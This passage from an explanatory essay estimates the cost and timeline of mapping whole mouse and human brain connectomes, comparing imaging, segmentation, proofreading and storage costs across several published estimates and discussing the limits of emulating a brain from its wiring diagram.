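Scaling this up to a whole mouse brain would be difficult, though. Expanded 16-fold in every direction, the brain would become about two litres of watery gel. Researchers usually expand slices 50-70 micrometres thick, so a whole brain would need around 200 slices, and each would have to swell without tearing or distorting. Axons would also have to be matched across every cut. Electron microscopy needs far more cuts, around 250,000, but each may do less damage.

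The largest nanoscale light microscope images of the mouse brain come from a different method, VIPS. Berkeley Lab reports that researchers used it to image two complete olfactory bulbs, the structures that process smell, and collected petabyte-scale data. They used the images to compare axons and their insulating sheaths in healthy and diseased mice. This is good evidence that light microscopes can handle large samples, but the team didn't trace every neuron, so the work is of little use for estimating the cost of a connectome.

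Cheaper imaging also doesn't by itself reduce the amount of proofreading needed. The LICONN team used the same kind of segmentation software as electron microscopy projects, then corrected the results by hand.

### Adding up the savings

Payne claims that PRISM can cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold. This assumes that PRISM nearly eliminates proofreading, that imaging becomes 10 times cheaper, and that segmentation becomes 10 to 100 times cheaper. The segmentation savings rely on more efficient software, which E11 staff helped to develop. The table below combines Payne's savings on imaging and segmentation with PATHFINDER's savings on proofreading. It excludes storage costs.

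| Step | Wellcome, 2023 | With PATHFINDER's saving | With cheaper imaging and segmentation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200-300 million | $200-300 million | $20-30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $800 million | $8-80 million |
| Proofreading | $7-21 billion | $83-250 million | $83-250 million |
| Total | $8-22 billion | $1.1-1.4 billion | $110-360 million |

All the savings together would cut the total cost by a factor of 60 to 70. A 100-fold reduction would require even cheaper proofreading. If segmentation still costs $800 million, the total can fall by a factor of at most about 27, regardless of other savings.

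Schons estimates that a mouse connectome would cost about $100 million over five years, just below the low end of the last column, citing expansion microscopy, PRISM and PATHFINDER. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates "low hundreds of millions" for the first mouse connectome and tens of millions for later ones, assuming that proofreading is basically automated. The higher figure fits the table better. A $100 million budget allows $1.43 per neuron, about 1/700 of the $1,000 that Schons gives for proofreading one rodent neuron today. If each remaining error takes minutes to fix, proofreading alone would cost several times the whole budget.

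The lowest estimate comes from Sam Rodriques, who in 2023 described a possible way to produce a mouse connectome for $10 million using light microscopy. The figure depends on eliminating proofreading, as the title of Rodriques's piece states. Payne cites it as a possible price for later brains, once a project has paid for development and microscopes. Rodriques also helped lead the imaging for PRISM's pilot study, so both this estimate and the hundredfold reduction are projections by people developing the method.

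A $10 million budget would leave almost nothing for storage. At LICONN's voxel size, one channel of a whole mouse brain takes up about 205 petabytes, and storing it would cost roughly $49 million a year at the earlier price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The project would have to compress its images almost immediately. That may be feasible, since Zanichelli and colleagues mention software that shrinks electron microscope data 128-fold, but the same approach would also have to preserve the thinnest axons in light microscope images.

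At least one earlier estimate in this field looks low. In 2014 Adam Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electron microscope imaging of a whole mouse brain could cost less than $100 million. Wellcome's 2023 estimate for the same step was two to three times as high.

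## What the mouse estimates imply for scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain (1.2 million cubic millimetres against 500), but only about 1,200 times as many neurons (86 billion against 70 million). The costs of cutting, imaging, storage and segmentation scale with volume, because they depend on the amount of tissue and the number of voxels. The cost of proofreading depends on the number of neurons and the time needed to correct each one, which is probably longer for human neurons because they tend to be larger and errors accumulate along fibres.

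Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 69 billion of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain. The other 17 billion are less than 600 times the number outside the mouse cerebellum, which is perhaps 30 million. Since the human brain has 2,400 times the volume, each of those human neurons has about four times as much tissue around it. Volume is therefore probably a better guide than neuron count for proofreading too.

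### Scaling up the 2023 estimate

Multiplying the figures from the Wellcome report by 2,400 gives:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 petabytes | 1.2 million petabytes (1.2 zettabytes) |
| Proofreading, lower published figure | 100,000 person-years | 240 million person-years |
| Proofreading, higher published range | 300,000 to 1 million person-years | 720 million to 2.4 billion person-years |
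| Total cost | $8-22 billion | $19-53 trillion |

Mineault and colleagues make nearly the same calculation in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* and get $20-59 trillion. The top of that range is about two years of US economic output. Even the lowest labour estimate exceeds what the entire US workforce could do in a year. If proofreading grew only with the number of neurons, the total would still be $11-28 trillion.

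### Microscopes for a ten-year scan

Imaging is a small part of the Wellcome budget, but at human scale it would be a huge project by itself. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene calculate that $100 million would buy 400 electron microscopes of one type, at $250,000 each. Together, these would image a mouse brain in 3.75 years and a human brain in 9,000 years.

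Finishing the human brain in ten years would take 900 times as many microscopes. The table does the same sum for other instruments, using the prices and speeds that Collins and colleagues give:

| Instrument | Price each | Time with $100 million of instruments | Number for a ten-year scan | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transmission electron microscope | $250,000 | 9,000 years | 360,000 | $90 billion |
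| Multibeam electron microscope | $4 million | 42,000 years | 105,000 | $420 billion |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope | $500,000 | 1,667 years | 33,000 | $17 billion |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | $300,000 | 34 years | 1,100 | $0.3 billion |

Beam deflection saves time by steering the electron beam across nine image tiles before the sample has to move. The speed in the table is a projection that seems to assume almost no downtime. At the 65% uptime that the microscope's developers used, the cost rises to about $24 billion.

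The estimate in the last row is much more speculative. It is based on the microscope from the VIPS study and assumes that researchers could expand the tissue further without losing speed or image quality. VIPS used twofold expansion, which was enough to follow axons but not to reconstruct all the dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's input) and synapses. At LICONN's 16-fold expansion, a human brain would fill about 5,000 litres of gel, compared with two litres for a mouse brain, and nobody has a reliable way to cut expanded tissue.

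Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the Wellcome report, say a ten-year scan would need about 30,000 electron microscopes. At $4 million each, those would cost $120 billion. This total is far lower than the one in the multibeam row because it assumes that each microscope images about 4 cubic millimetres a year, nearly four times the rate used in that row. None of these totals includes staff or upkeep. Multiplying Wellcome's whole imaging budget by 2,400 gives $480-720 billion.

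Storage adds less to the cost than one might expect. Google Research said in 2023 that a human connectome could require a zettabyte of data, which was beyond existing technology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2-2.8 zettabytes because they allow two bytes per voxel. Collins and colleagues price hard disks at $11 per terabyte, so disks to hold 1.2 zettabytes would cost about $13 billion. Compressing the images 128-fold as they came off the microscopes would cut the disk cost to roughly $100 million. Keeping them uncompressed in the cloud would cost almost $290 billion a year at the list price used for the mouse.

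### The largest human sample so far

One human sample, H01, provides a useful check on these extrapolations from mice. It is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy. Researchers at Harvard and Google imaged about 1.05 cubic millimetres of it, which took one multibeam microscope 326 days and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same rates, a whole human brain would take about a million microscope-years and produce 1.6 zettabytes, reasonably close to the figure scaled up from the mouse.

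H01 is less informative about proofreading. The software identified about 16,000 cells, but the original release included only 104 that people had proofread. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 150 million person-years. This estimate is probably too low because the sample is a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick. Most long axons leave it almost immediately, and the experts corrected only the parts inside.

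Some evidence also suggests that scaling by volume overstates the work of checking synapses. Automated detection found 150 million synapses in H01, compared with 523 million in the MICrONS block, which is about the same size. The two projects used different software, and a single patient's cortex can't represent the whole human brain. But if human tissue has fewer synapses per cubic millimetre than mouse tissue, the cost of checking them would grow by much less than 2,400 times.

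### The optimistic case

Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions, if software basically automates proofreading. Schons gets these figures by multiplying the price of a mouse connectome by 1,000, which is less than either scaling factor. Multiplying $200 million, a figure within Schons's range for the first mouse connectome, by 2,400 instead gives $480 billion.

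Mapping a human brain for $100 billion may still be possible. If imaging and segmentation became as cheap as Payne hopes, they would cost $67-264 billion. To keep the total near $100 billion, proofreading would then have to cost almost nothing, but even with PATHFINDER's full 84-fold saving, it would add $200-600 billion.

Schons separately estimates that the first human whole brain emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's function from its measured structure and activity, and Schons lists a wiring diagram among its requirements. Yet the first human wiring diagram alone is estimated to cost $100 billion, more than the entire emulation. The most likely explanation is that the connectome figure assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure allows for two decades of falling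 costs. The lower figure shouldn't be read as the price of scanning a human brain with anything like current equipment.

The emulation estimate is also very uncertain. Schons calls it optimistic and makes it conditional on first emulating a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The emulation would be of a generic human brain, built from many people's data, without any particular person's memories.

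*NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives a far more optimistic estimate, that a human connectome could be within reach in under ten years for less than $1 billion. This relies on barcodes that eliminate proofreading and on large improvements in imaging, segmentation and storage, which together might bring the cost below $1 million per cubic centimetre. At exactly $1 million, a human brain would cost $1.2 billion. Payne is a co-author, and PRISM, the method closest to this plan, is still at the pilot stage. Collins and colleagues suggest a range that seems easier to defend, 25-50 years using expansion and light-sheet microscopes, though they call even that highly uncertain.

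### Mapping only the large axons

The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data. Compression might make the data manageable, but the number of microscopes needed is another reason to doubt that such a scan is feasible.

The institute's researchers propose to map most of the large axons instead. These are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation, and run through the white matter. The team stains, clears and expands the tissue, then images it with light-sheet microscopes at lower resolution. It has centimetre-scale datasets and is working up to larger parts of the human brain. According to the institute, nobody has traced an axon through human white matter from source to target, so even a partial map would be new. But like the projection maps in BRAIN CONNECTS, it would leave out individual synapses.

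An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has a similar aim, using X-rays from synchrotrons (large particle accelerators). Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can image a cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 2.3 years of continuous operation. Its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is far too coarse to resolve synapses. Other researchers have resolved synapses with X-rays, but only in tiny samples.

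### Why a connectome is not an emulation

An emulation has to reproduce the neurons' activity as well as their wiring, and that activity has to arise from the same underlying causes. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

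Experience with the roundworm suggests that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on emulating small nervous systems, notes that scientists have the worm's full wiring diagram but still haven't emulated its brain activity. Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Schons describes a 2024 model, built from the fly connectome, that reproduced some of the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model couldn't learn or fly.

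Electron microscope images reveal little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which affect how strongly and quickly it responds. Expansion microscopy can label these proteins, but researchers have labeled only about 20 kinds in one sample, and Schons says an accurate model might need hundreds. A scan also captures the brain at a single moment, while synapses keep changing as an animal learns. A model without this plasticity couldn't form lasting memories.

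Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a brain's activity before scanning it, but they can't yet do this for a whole mammalian brain. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the total, and are too slow to capture every signal. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only in the outer 1-1.5 millimetres. In people, a single electrode probe can record about 100 neurons at once during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

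One proposal is to work out rules for how structure predicts activity in fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then apply those rules to mammals. Schons calls the approach speculative. If it fails, even a perfect human connectome might not produce a working emulation.

### Would faster AI shorten the schedule?

Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole pipeline. Chemistry limits how fast tissue can be prepared, many steps have to happen in order, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for the mouse connectome alone, which would leave roughly a decade between that and Schons's human emulation.

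The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the best case for a much shorter schedule. Its author used the AI model Claude for many of the rough calculations. The essay accepts that tissue work limits how short the schedule can be, but argues that chemical preparation takes only several weeks. More microscopes would speed up imaging, and sufficiently advanced AI would make segmentation and proofreading almost free. The essay estimates that with about $10 billion of equipment, the whole process, including tests on mice, might take six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

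The two sides disagree partly because Schons is forecasting for a small field with limited money, while the essay's scenario has superintelligent AI and a very large budget. Their main disagreement is over how many attempts the work would need. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that forgot to label an important protein would have to start again with another brain. AI could help choose better experiments, but it couldn't make neurons grow or gels set much faster.

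The essay's equipment estimate also looks too low. The estimate is about 16,000 light microscopes to scan a human brain in a year, assuming the speed of an existing microscope, ExA-SPIM, and the resolution of LICONN. ExA-SPIM's voxels are at least 1,000 nanometres wide. To match LICONN's resolution, researchers would have to expand the tissue about 100-fold in each direction, compared with the 16-fold to 24-fold achieved so far, or build an equally fast microscope with much sharper optics. AI might help design such a microscope, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

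The essay argues that even on this schedule, emulation would come too late to matter for the transition to advanced AI. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before Schons's date. Emulations would then arrive at least several months after that and compete with AI systems that do the same work far more cheaply, since each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. The author concedes that research spending on the scale of the AI industry's could make emulation possible considerably sooner, but doubts that anyone will spend that much in time.
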